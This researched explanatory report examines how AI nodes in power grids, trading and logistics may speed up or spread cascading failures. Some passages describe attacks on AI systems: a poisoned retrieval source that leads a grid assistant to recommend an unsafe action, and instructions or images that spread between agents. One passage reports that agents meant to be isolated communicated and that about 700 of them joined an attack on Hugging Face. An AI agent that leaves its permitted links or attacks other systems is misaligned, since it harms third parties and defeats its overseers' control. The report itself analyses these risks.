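# AI in Critical Infrastructure Networks: Cascading Failures, Speed and Correlated Behaviour

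## Infrastructure networks and where AI makes decisions in them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would soon harm a whole society: electricity, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. The term covers organisations as well as machines. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK*, a survey of security research, that these systems tend to have old equipment that new software has to fit around, depend on one another in complicated ways, and have little tolerance for failure. People and simple automatic devices have long run them together. Some operators now hand part of the people's work to AI systems, and tests of any single system will not show whether this makes a failure in one place more or less likely to spread.

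### Nodes, links and cascades

Suppose a city imports electricity over two power lines, and a grid operator monitors the flows from a control room. On the edge of the city, a company owns a large battery that it charges when power is cheap and discharges when power is expensive. The operator and the company are both nodes, meaning people, organisations, devices or programs that receive inputs and act within the network. A link is a connection through which one node affects another, such as a power line, the market price that the company watches, or the telephone the operator can use to call the company.

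One night a storm brings down one of the lines. Its load shifts at once to the other line, which cannot carry that much for long. A protection relay (a device that disconnects equipment when the current stays too high) begins to time the overload. If the battery discharges, the city needs less imported power and the second line may stay in service. If the battery keeps charging because its owner still sees the price from before the storm, the relay disconnects the second line and the city loses power. A cascade is a sequence like this, in which one failure or reaction causes others.

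The relay protected the line as its makers intended, the battery owner followed the price, and neither device malfunctioned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the general point that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally.

A cascade can also spread beyond the sector where it began. Thapa and colleagues use the term "cross-system cascade" for a local AI failure, compromise or bad decision that passes into other infrastructure. They stress that some of the routes won't appear on a map of wires and pipes. For example, two utilities with no physical connection may still run the same software or depend on the same AI model.

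### Kinds of automation, and the difference between advice and action

The relay in the example is fixed-rule automation, meaning hardware or software that follows rules someone wrote in advance. An engineer can read the rules and predict what the device will do, but it does not always work well. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, still uses fixed rules to check for faulty market prices, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). These checks are time-consuming and error-prone, and some faults could go unnoticed for more than six months.

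A learned controller does one task, using a decision rule it gets from data or from trial and error. One example is a program that learns when to charge a battery by training on thousands of simulated days. A forecasting model is a borderline case because it controls nothing on its own, but becomes part of a controller once its output triggers an action with no person in between.

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) that plans and acts through software tools. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in that objective enforces the laws that govern current in a circuit. A model can therefore present a wrong voltage as confidently as a right one. To address this, the paper proposes a hybrid with fixed-rule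 software at its core. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result, while a conventional solver does the arithmetic and a separate check determines whether the number reaches the operator. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has failed.

Utilities and journalists often call optimisation software AI. It searches a large set of options for the best one according to equations that engineers wrote, and it needs no training. In how it affects a network's behaviour, it is closer to fixed-rule automation, because people can inspect the rule it follows.

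Whether a system advises or acts does not depend on how it works inside. A system that advises recommends an action that a person must approve, while a system that acts sends the command itself. A relay is very simple but acts alone, whereas an elaborate AI agent may only answer questions. Some systems act alone within a limit and escalate larger decisions.

Human approval of an AI's recommendations protects a network only to the extent that the person has the time and independent information to disagree. It may be a firm barrier in quiet conditions, but Thapa and colleagues construct a hypothetical case in which it fails. A transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and an attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible.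 An operator who is short of time and weary of alarms accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Thapa and colleagues do not report any such incident.

### What may change when AI nodes replace people

Hammond and colleagues start from the premise that AI systems take over roles that people held, and argue that this may change the network in three ways. The network may become much larger, because anyone can copy a program quickly. Interactions may become much faster, because software passes on information and acts sooner than people do. Links may become much denser, because an agent that can handle many kinds of input and many tools has more possible counterparts than a program built for one job.

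Hammond and colleagues also expect the pattern of links to change. AI systems may come to deal with one another more than with people, because other AI systems are always available, respond faster, cost less or are easier to connect to, or even because of some bias. A few systems could then become more central to the network than anyone planned. In trade, cheap transactions between AI systems could link many buyers and sellers who would otherwise not have found it worthwhile to deal with each other. A developer's update could connect or disconnect a vast number of dependent programs at once. Hammond and colleagues also warn of phase transitions, where a gradual change in the links causes a sudden change in how the whole network behaves.

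Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so many agents may run on a small number of similar models and share their faults. Hammond and colleagues make this argument but note that newer developers had recently produced competitive models for less money.

In one of their own experiments, Hammond and colleagues tested how errors grow as they travel. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, then had the older GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. At the start, GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite the figure had fallen below 60%. These are early models, and nothing in the chain compared a rewrite with the original, whereas a grid operator can compare a suspicious reading with a second meter. Hammond and colleagues also cite work by Gu and others in which a single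 doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated population of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the population. Both experiments used language models passing messages to each other, so for power lines, order books and lorries the account is a set of predictions that must be tested with evidence from those networks.

Two things complicate the predictions. First, faster reactions can help or harm a network. In the storm example, a battery that reacted within a second to the loss of the line would have helped, and the harm came from a node that reacted too late to new information. Second, Hammond and colleagues compare AI with people, but much infrastructure already runs on software. If a learned controller replaces a relay that responds in a fraction of a second, the network gains little speed, and the main change is in how predictable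 the response is. If utilities all bought their old relays from one manufacturer, their equipment was already alike before they adopted AI. The effect of each AI system therefore depends on what did the job before and on whether the new system needs anyone's permission to act.

### Grid control rooms

In Switzerland's national grid control room, an AI tool called the Optimizer acts without approval (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid, which runs the country's transmission grid, must keep generation and consumption equal at every moment so that the frequency stays at 50 hertz. It corrects imbalances by activating control energy. Operators used to estimate the coming imbalance and choose among the markets for control energy by hand, often without time to study all the data. Swissgrid first introduced the Optimizer as an adviser, but the operators, who had done this work for decades, were sceptical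 and hardly used it, partly because consulting it took so long. Swissgrid even brought in interns to help in the control centre and raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it automated the step instead. The tool now forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them itself.

AI therefore replaced manual work here, through a program that had made little difference while it was advisory and people were free to ignore it. In a media release of April 2026, Swissgrid (2026) specified that activation is automatic only up to a certain threshold, and put the cost saving at around 20 million euros. Operators still check the results and keep higher-level control and monitoring. The saving is Swissgrid's own figure and doesn't show whether the frequency has become steadier. The Swiss arrangement is also a weak test of concerns about large numbers of AI nodes, because a single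 organisation with a view of the whole grid runs a single system.

Elsewhere, the tools in daily use mostly advise. At the grid operator TenneT, GridOptions suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how the lines connect, which reroutes the power. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations grows so fast with the size of the grid that no person could search them all. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes an optimisation method that makes recommendations for later the same day or the next day. The tool supports operators more than it replaces them. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, counts it among the first AI-based tools in transmission operators' control rooms and notes that communication runs only from the tool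 to the operator. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, found partly developed and operational tools for this kind of rerouting at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. It judged the technology to be at an early stage, and by no means all of the tools are AI in the sense of a trained model.

By August 2025, the Texas grid operator ERCOT was using two learned forecasting tools, neither of which issues commands. One forecasts the charge left in the grid's batteries, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers who can adjust their use. Both update hourly and look two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is the average of seven trained models, with an additional neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging helps only to the extent that the seven models make different mistakes, a condition that matters a good deal when many systems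 learn from the same data. ERCOT was also developing a learned detector for faulty prices, which would improve on and replace the older software that uses the fixed rules described above. The other uses it listed, from tracing oscillations to predicting which power plants will fail, were possibilities for the future. ERCOT attributes the slow pace partly to models that are hard to explain.

Chinese practice looks similar, at least on the available accounts. On 30 July 2025, a few hours after Typhoon Co-may made landfall in Zhejiang province, a human dispatcher in the city of Jiaxing handled a tripped circuit with the help of a program named Qihang. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, describes Qihang as an auxiliary system for decisions, though it also calls it a "virtual chief dispatcher". One reason for the caution, according to an interviewee in Dialogue Earth, is that current legislation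 cannot assign responsibility for an error that such a tool makes, so a grid that puts reliability first uses AI mostly to assist.

AI agents and other tools built on language models are further from directly controlling grid equipment. California's grid operator is piloting a generative AI product for managing outages, according to Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*. In Germany, the research organisation Fraunhofer is running an assistant named GridCompanion in a laboratory, and VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) presents it as an advantage that the assistant does not interfere with grid operations. A European research consortium has released AINETUS, which gives operators recommendations, as open-source software (Jones 2026, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*). In Britain, research projects with Tapestry,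 a venture inside Alphabet, aim to bring AI into the control room; NESO's *The Volta programme* describes them as innovation projects. Rojas and colleagues find that the literature consists of task-specific systems with no shared way of evaluating them.

The most detailed picture of these prototypes comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa, a demonstration program that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and has recently begun to suggest basic actions. EPRI states that its safeguards eliminate invented answers, a strong claim for any system that uses a language model. A second program, Raphson, uses a group of AI agents to carry out planning studies once an engineer has approved the scope. Raphson never touches a live grid, but EPRI is testing it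 on relay protection, and the tasks it lists for a protection agent include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings. If engineers adopted those settings, the agent would indirectly affect how thousands of fixed-rule devices respond in the next storm. Raphson can run on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the utility's own computers, so it does not by itself push utilities towards the same model, though their purchasing habits might.

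Surveys suggest more activity than this because they measure investment. S&P Global reports on a 2026 survey of utilities and oil and gas companies in which 54% of general-purpose applications had already received some AI investment, with a further 35% expected to follow within twelve months. Spending on an application doesn't show what decisions it is allowed to make. Much of the spending may also be on long-established uses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that infrastructure companies have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years.

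Control rooms are only one kind of node. A battery owner can automate its trading without permission from the grid operator's software team, and automation could spread faster among such owners than in control rooms.

### Trading firms and logistics

Much less is documented about who uses which systems in finance and logistics. Hammond and colleagues state that groups of advanced AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars, though they call such groups relatively rare. They do not give the agents' share of trading volume or establish how far people review the orders. The baseline differs from that of a control room because trading firms used fixed-rule programs to place orders at high speed long before language models existed. A learned system on a trading desk will therefore often have replaced older software that already acted on its own. In those cases, the prediction that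 AI will make the network faster barely applies, and the prediction that it will make nodes more alike matters more.

Hammond and colleagues' example from logistics is the automated warehouse, where many machines share a floor. They regard it as a highly controlled setting that avoids the most severe risks. A warehouse usually has one owner, who can decide which machines enter and can stop them all. Ports, roads and supply chains have no such owner, so safe operation in warehouses is weak evidence that AI will operate safely in those networks.

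## How a local failure spreads through a network

When the storm brought down one of the city's two power lines, the outcome depended on how that failure affected the nodes around it. Researchers use three simple models for this step. In the branching model, each failure causes a certain number of further failures on average. In the load-sharing model, the working lines or devices take on the load of the failed ones. In the threshold model, a node changes its state once enough of its neighbours have done so. All three models leave out most of what happens in a real grid or market, but each has only a few parameters, so we can ask which parameters an AI system might change.

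### The branching model

Suppose that each failure causes *m* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *m* failures in the next round, *m*² in the round after that, and so on. As long as *m* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.8 the expected total is 5 failures, and with *m* = 0.95 it is 20. A small increase in *m* adds more failures as *m* approaches 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.04 expected failures, whereas going from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 5.

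Once *m* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, but an individual cascade can still stop early if the first few failures happen to cause no others. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, therefore slightly overstates the result when it concludes that the cascade continues until every node has failed.

The model contains no physics. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) treats this as an advantage because researchers can estimate *m* from fairly few records and then use it to predict how many outages will follow. If there are several kinds of failure, or two networks that depend on each other, a table of averages replaces *m*.

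Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, measured *m* for a large North American utility with 614 transmission lines, using 14 years of outage records. They grouped successive outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and within each cascade they started a new round after any gap of more than a minute. This gave *m* = 0.28, or about 1.4 outages in total per initial outage. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first round.

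Large events can still occur occasionally when the average is low. Only 0.2% of events took out more than five lines in the first round, but 2.7% did once later rounds were included. The average also varies with conditions. For cascades in which the dispatchers recorded no weather-related cause, *m* was 0.13, and for the 21% with such a cause it was 0.55. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a storm can bring down several lines independently within the hour and the method counts the later ones as consequences of the first. Dobson and colleagues raise this problem, which means 0.55 probably overstates how far one failure caused another.

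### Shared loads and the N-1 rule

In the branching model, *m* is a given number. The load-sharing model explains why it can rise. Suppose ten parallel lines each carry 80 units of power and can carry at most 90. If one line fails, the other nine have to carry all 800 units, or 88.9 each, and they hold. If two lines fail at the same moment, the remaining eight would have to carry 100 units each, so all eight fail.

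In more complicated cases, the collapse takes several stages. In *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009), the load of a failed element passes to the others. Any that are now above their limit fail and pass on their load in turn, until a stage produces no new failures. The model divides the load randomly, but in a real grid the division depends on the electrical properties of the available paths, and one nearby line may take most of the extra load.

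Grid operators guard against such collapses with the N-1 rule, under which a grid of N components must survive the loss of any one of them. The ten lines only just meet this rule. If each carried 82 units instead of 80, an increase of 2.5%, a single failure would leave 91.1 units on each of the other nine, and all of them would fail. *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids* (2015) finds the same kind of abrupt jump in the fraction of failed lines as the initial load rises. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites work suggesting that at a critical level of load, blackout sizes follow a power law, meaning that large blackouts are rarer than small ones but far more common than a bell curve would imply. Adding capacity or reducing load shrinks cascades in every model that *Threshold for the Outbreak of Cascading Failures in Degree-degree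 Uncorrelated Networks* (2015) considers.

The N-1 rule covers one loss at a time. After the first failure, the nine remaining lines no longer comply, because a second loss would overload the other eight. To comply again, the operator has to reduce the total they carry from 800 units to 720 by sending power along other paths, changing which power stations run or disconnecting customers. There is time to do this if the second failure comes ten hours later, but not if it comes in the same minute.

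A stricter rule that covered the loss of any two lines would let each of the ten lines carry only 72 units. It would also require checking many more cases, because a grid with 614 lines has 614 possible single losses and 188,191 possible pairs.

Simultaneous failures are much more common than chance would suggest. In the records that Dobson and colleagues studied, 8.4% of initial events involved two outages at practically the same time. If lines failed independently, at most 0.2% would. In just over half of these pairs, the two lines met at one junction, compared with only 2% of pairs drawn at random, weighted by how often each line fails. Dobson and colleagues suspect that protective equipment at substations disconnects two lines together for certain faults. Engineers can plan for such a pair as if it were one component. Pairs in unconnected places are harder to foresee. When several lines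 failed at once in separate places, further outages followed 25% of the time, against 16% when the lines were connected. Most of these events therefore went no further. The N-1 rule doesn't guarantee that a grid will survive two failures at once, but a real grid often has enough spare capacity to do so.

This matters for AI because a fault in software that many operators share could cause failures in separate places at the same time.

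### Nodes that follow their neighbours

Many nodes in infrastructure networks are decision-makers that watch one another. A fuel distributor, for example, may start hoarding once enough other distributors do. Watts (2002) models this behaviour in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. In the model, a node switches state when the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches the node's threshold, and it never switches back.

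At a threshold of 0.18, a node with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours needs two, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can switch it, and stable if not. A small shock can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends across it. Once that cluster has switched, many stable nodes have several switched neighbours, so they switch as well.

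The early part of such a cascade is a branching process, and Watts's condition for a large cascade amounts to *m* being above 1. To calculate *m*, imagine following a random link to the node at its end. If the node is stable, count zero. If it is vulnerable, count the other links that lead onward from it. The average count is

*m* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ pₖ* / *z*,

where *pₖ* is the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, *ρₖ* is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. For a randomly wired network in which every node has a threshold of 0.18, the formula gives an *m* of just under 1 when nodes average one neighbour, about 1.9 when they average three and about 0.3 when they average eight. With too few links, the cascade has no path to follow. With too many, each node has so many neighbours that one of them cannot change its state.

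Near the upper end of the range, large cascades are rare but enormous. In one set of simulations with an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one of 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, and it covered about the whole network. Operators of such a network would see small disturbances repeatedly die out and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it was safe.

As described earlier, Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks denser. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that more interconnection makes problems more likely to spread from an AI system to others, and that AI systems in closed settings pose less severe risks. They offer no measurements, and in Watts's model the claim about interconnection holds over only part of the range of connectivity. The effect of extra links depends largely on the rule that the nodes follow.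 Each link gives a malicious instruction another way into a program that obeys after one reading, as Kolt and colleagues' argument suggests, but extra links make a program harder to mislead if it compares twenty meters before acting.

Watts also found that large cascades occurred over a wider range of conditions when thresholds varied more between nodes, because some nodes were then very easy to switch. This counts against the common worry about many operators using the same AI model, since identical thresholds would make a cascade from one small shock less likely. But Watts started each cascade from a single node, whereas a flaw in a shared model could set off many nodes at once.

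Networks with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, were less prone to cascades from random shocks but more exposed to shocks that struck a hub. In a network that averages five links per node, a hub with 50 links is about ten times as likely as a typical node to start a large cascade when the network is close to the limits of the range in which such cascades are possible.

Protecting certain nodes with a moderate number of links may limit a cascade better than protecting the hubs. Singh, Chandrasekar and Senthilkumar (2024) found this in *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* when they compared ways of choosing which nodes to protect in simulated cascades. In their simulations, a node fails when too few of its neighbours still work. A hub seldom fails because of one neighbour, and a node with very few links passes little on, but the nodes in between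 fail easily and have enough links to make others fail. Protecting a selected group of them kept the simulated network intact, but only if the protection never failed. Singh and colleagues also applied their method to a map of the US power grid, but they did not calculate how power flows, so their findings are better evidence about networks of decision-makers than about power lines.

No one has settled which real networks behave like the model. Watts noted in 2002 that there was too little data on cascade sizes to tell which of his two patterns, if either, fitted a given system.

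### What an AI node could change

Taken together, the models have five parameters that an AI system could move, and each could move either way.

| Parameter | Change that limits cascades | Change that worsens them |
|---|---|---|
| Further failures per failure (*m*) | The system detects an overload earlier or finds a better route for the power | The system reacts to a false alarm and disconnects working equipment |
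| Spare capacity | Better forecasts help the operator keep reserves where they are needed | The owner uses better forecasts to run equipment closer to its limits |
| Number of initial failures | The system spots a worn part before it breaks | One fault affects many devices at once |
| Threshold for following others | The system waits for independent confirmation | The system acts on the first signal from a neighbour |
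| Number of links | The system compares more sources before acting | The system opens new paths for faults and bad instructions |

Earlier detection lowers *m* because it leaves time to act between one failure and the next. In the storm example, a program that started discharging the battery within seconds could have kept the second line in service. Better rerouting lowers *m* by sending power over lines with spare capacity.

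Suppose an AI tool prevented one in four of the follow-on outages in the records of Dobson and colleagues. The expected total would fall from 1.15 outages to 1.11 in cascades without a weather-related cause, and from 2.2 to 1.7 in weather-related cascades. Most of the benefit would come in storms, when a learned system is also most likely to encounter conditions that were rare in its training data.

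Owners can also use the benefit of such tools to run the grid closer to its limits. Suppose that a rerouting tool lets the operator of the ten lines carry 81 units on each instead of 80. The grid still meets the N-1 rule, since the loss of one line leaves exactly 90 units on each of the others, but there is no margin left for forecast error. An optimiser with the N-1 rule built in cannot break the rule in its own calculations, but it can use up the margin that cautious operators used to leave. Owners will see the savings long before they see the added risk.

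These directions follow from the models, but the size of the effects has to be measured. Utilities already collect the outage times that Dobson and colleagues used, so an operator could calculate *m* for the years before and after it introduced an AI tool. It would need to compare periods with similar weather, and the comparison would take years because long cascades are rare.

### How wrong information spreads

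An operator can see a failed line on the screen but may be unable to tell a wrong number from a right one. A failed line can pass on only its own load, but a program can send copies of a faulty forecast to every other program that requests it. If each recipient accepts the forecast and forwards it to two more, *m* is 2. The damage can also be physical. Raman and others, whom Hammond and colleagues cite, showed how coordinated misinformation about energy use could destabilise a power grid and even cause blackouts.

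Errors can also build up as information passes along a chain. In the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-3.5 lost more than a third of its correct answers over eight rewrites. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite kept about 94% of the remaining correct answers. Someone who tested only one rewrite would have seen a drop of five or six percentage points and might well have accepted it.

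The rate is out of date, and some of the omissions may have been deliberate. The styles included a humorous one and one for teenagers, and a light rewrite can leave out a detail without stating anything false. Newer models lose less at each step, but the same arithmetic applies whenever each program works only from the previous program's output.

Other experiments in the same report planted errors deliberately. Ju and others altered a model's internal parameters so that it treated a falsehood as fact. The falsehood spread through a group chat among agents and persisted because the agents stored and retrieved earlier information. Lee and Tiwari wrote instructions that each compromised agent forwarded to the next. In both cases, switching off the first faulty agent would not remove what it had already passed on.

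In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues studied how the pattern of links between agents affects the outcome. They simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing a simple game in which two agents meet, each chooses one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the scoring does not reward agreement across the whole population. The researchers used tables of probabilities that earlier research had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, rather than querying a language model at every meeting. All four were older models by the time of the study.

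For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long. A modest number of extra links removed most of the delay. With sixteen neighbours per agent, QwQ-32B populations took at most 1.8 times as long to agree, whichever pair of words they were choosing between.

Fewer links sometimes helped the agents agree. With one pair of words, the Llama agents never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but they agreed in every run when each had four fixed neighbours. Agreement failed again when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, which showed that it had depended on repeated contact with the same few partners.

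They also measured how large a minority it took to overturn a word the population had settled on. They made some agents always use the other word and looked for the smallest share of such agents that changed the population's choice in at least half the runs. On the network with the most prominent hubs, the median share was 3% when these agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. An attacker could therefore change the population's choice by placing a few such agents in well-connected positions, without breaking into any existing agent. This makes a faulty or hostile node at a hub risky, even though Singh and colleagues found hubs a poor choice for protection against failures that begin elsewhere.

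Tests in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how well a population resists change. For Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took 29% of the population in such a test but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, it took 24% in the test and 31% with four neighbours. An engineer could not tell from the shape of the network alone whether the test would overstate or understate the share needed.

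The game has no correct answer, and the agents can't check anything outside the conversation. It is therefore a reasonable model of AI agents that have to settle on one of two equally good procedures, such as which of them gives way when both want to use the same line. It is a poor model of agents that report a voltage, because a meter reading can show that they are wrong even if they all agree. The percentages should not carry over to a real network, because the game had only two words and the agents remembered only five meetings.

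A study of this kind also starts from a known set of links, but the owner of a real system may not know all of its links. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. A diagram of the permitted links would have shown no connections between the agents.

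## How reaction speed affects stability

Faster software at the battery would have helped in the storm example, but a network can also become unstable when many nodes respond strongly to the same signal. Whether speed helps depends on delay, which is the time between a change in the network and a node's response, and gain, which is how strongly a node responds to a given change.

### Correcting an error with old measurements

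Suppose a grid's frequency has drifted from 50 hertz, and let *x* be the size of the deviation. Batteries across the grid discharge when the frequency is too low and charge when it is too high, but each acts on a measurement that is *d* seconds old. The simplest model of this is

dx/dt = −*K x*(*t* − *d*),

where *K* is the combined gain of all the batteries. In words, the batteries push the deviation back towards zero at a rate proportional to what it was *d* seconds ago.

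With no delay, the deviation always decays, and a larger *K* makes it decay faster. With a delay, the batteries keep pushing the frequency in the same direction for *d* seconds after the deviation reaches zero, because their measurements still show the old error. This makes the frequency overshoot, and the batteries then have to correct the new error.

At the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, the swings stay the same size, so they can be written as *x* = cos(ω*t*). The left side of the equation then becomes −ω sin(ω*t*), and the right side becomes −*K* cos(ω*t* − ω*d*). The shortest delay at which the two sides match is a quarter of a cycle, so ω*d* = π/2 and *K* = ω. The boundary is therefore at *K* × *d* = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out below this value and grow above it. At the boundary, one full swing takes exactly four times the delay, which can help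 an engineer trace an oscillation to its source.

Suppose there are 100 batteries, each with a gain of 0.01 per second and a delay of one second, so *K* and *K* × *d* are both 1. A deviation that starts at 1 overshoots to −0.5, swings back to about 0.24 and settles. If another 100 identical batteries join, *K* × *d* rises to 2. The same deviation then overshoots to −1.5, swings to about 2.1 and keeps growing. The original batteries work exactly as before, so testing any one of them alone would not reveal the instability. With a one-second delay, the system is stable with up to 157 of these batteries.

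Faster reaction steadies the network if the gain stays fixed. Halving the delay of the 200 batteries to half a second reduces *K* × *d* to 1, and the swings die out. But if the faster equipment is so profitable that 500 owners install it, *K* rises to 5 and the product to 2.5, which makes the network less stable than before the upgrade. Faster reaction destabilises a network when the total gain rises by a larger factor than the delay falls. AI could easily have this effect, because copying a program costs little and each copy adds to the gain.

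The limit of 1.57 is specific to this equation and won't hold for every real controller, but the trade-off between delay and gain applies more broadly. Real batteries have a maximum power, so their swings eventually stop growing, and batteries with different delays don't all overshoot at the same moment.

### Constant disturbances and well-connected nodes

Customers switch things on and off all the time, so a real grid always has new deviations to correct. Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays*, added random disturbances to the same equation. Without a delay, more gain always reduced the fluctuations. With a delay, the fluctuations were smallest when *K* × *d* was about 0.73, less than half the stability limit, and grew at higher values.

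In the battery example, the frequency would be steadiest with 73 batteries. For a given delay and level of disturbance, the variance of the deviation (the average of its square) is proportional to (1 + sin *y*)/(*y* cos *y*), where *y* = *K* × *d*. With 20 batteries the variance is about twice the minimum, with 100 it is about 11% above the minimum, and with 150 it is six times the minimum even though the network is still stable. Operators who track these fluctuations could therefore notice the problem before the network becomes unstable. The minimum variance is proportional to the delay, so once the gain is right, only faster reaction can steady the network further.

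Hunt and colleagues also studied networks in which each node adjusts to its neighbours instead of to one shared signal. The most connected node then largely determines the limit, so hubs are a weakness here too. If each link has a gain of 1 per second and the delay is a tenth of a second, the network always settles when no node has more than seven links and never settles when any node has 16 or more. *Network Coordination and Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (2012) adds that in randomly wired networks, the largest number of links at any one node grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so such networks can grow a good deal before delay becomes a problem.

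Hunt and colleagues simulated a 100-node network with hubs and a delay 20% above its limit. The nodes drifted apart exponentially, but the network settled when they skipped enough of their adjustments at random. According to the formula, cutting the gain of every link by just over a sixth would also be enough. When the nodes made no adjustments at all, they drifted apart much more slowly than when they made all of them. *Analytic treatment of the network synchronization problem with time delays* (2010) analyses this trade-off mathematically and explains the mechanism behind it. When swings are growing, the best immediate response may be to make every node react less, though this is hard to accept in an emergency.

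### Price jumps too fast for people

Stock markets provide a large record of events too fast for anyone to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, or about twelve per trading day across all the shares they examined. Johnson and others reported the same count in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

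Some of the jumps lasted only 25 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They also found that the sizes of jumps lasting more than a second fitted a power law, as price changes over longer periods do, but that the fit broke down once they included shorter jumps. They took this as the timescale at which people stop taking part and programs alone set the price.

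Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader's strategy is a rule for what to do next, given the last few price moves. A program that must act in milliseconds has no time to examine a long history, so it has few distinct strategies available. If programs look at only three past moves, the model has 16 distinct strategies, and 1,000 programs would put an average of more than 60 on each. Programs on the same strategy buy or sell together without intending to. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, so four times as many traders would make the swings four times as large. With plenty of strategies, swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders, so the same increase would only double them.

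Critics accept that the jumps were fast but dispute the cause. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of them from four volatile months, including May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash. They traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order trades immediately on a chosen exchange, even if other exchanges offer better prices, as long as the trader also sends orders to take the best displayed prices elsewhere. American rules protected only those best prices, so a large order could use up all the remaining offers on one exchange while better ones went unfilled on another. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 from sweep orders, and recovered immediately.

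Johnson and colleagues had argued that regulation was an unlikely cause because upward and downward jumps were about equally common. That symmetry is evidence against a rule that affects only falling prices, but it does not rule out Golub and colleagues' explanation, because traders can use sweep orders to buy as well as to sell.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008, all in shares of large American companies. They attributed a price change of at least 0.5% to a single large order in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward jumps. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple only nine. They attributed this difference to the many gaps between the prices at which people were offering to trade Goldman shares. Their data recorded times only to the second, so they spaced the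 trades evenly within each second and called for the study to be repeated with finer data. A large order may also come from a program, so its presence does not show that a person caused the price change.

Large orders may not explain all of these events. Of the seconds with at least one event, 9% had more than one. In one second in December 2008, eight crashes hit the shares of six energy companies. One trader selling a basket of energy shares could have caused that, but so could many programs reacting to the same news.

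On balance, the critics have the better evidence about most of the individual jumps, and crowding remains possible for the rest. Either way, the events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, which was too short for people to step in, so any protection had to be automatic and in place beforehand. The data long predate today's AI agents and mostly concern what happens when a large order enters a market with few offers, so they are weak evidence that faster programs cause instability through feedback.

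### How fast different nodes react

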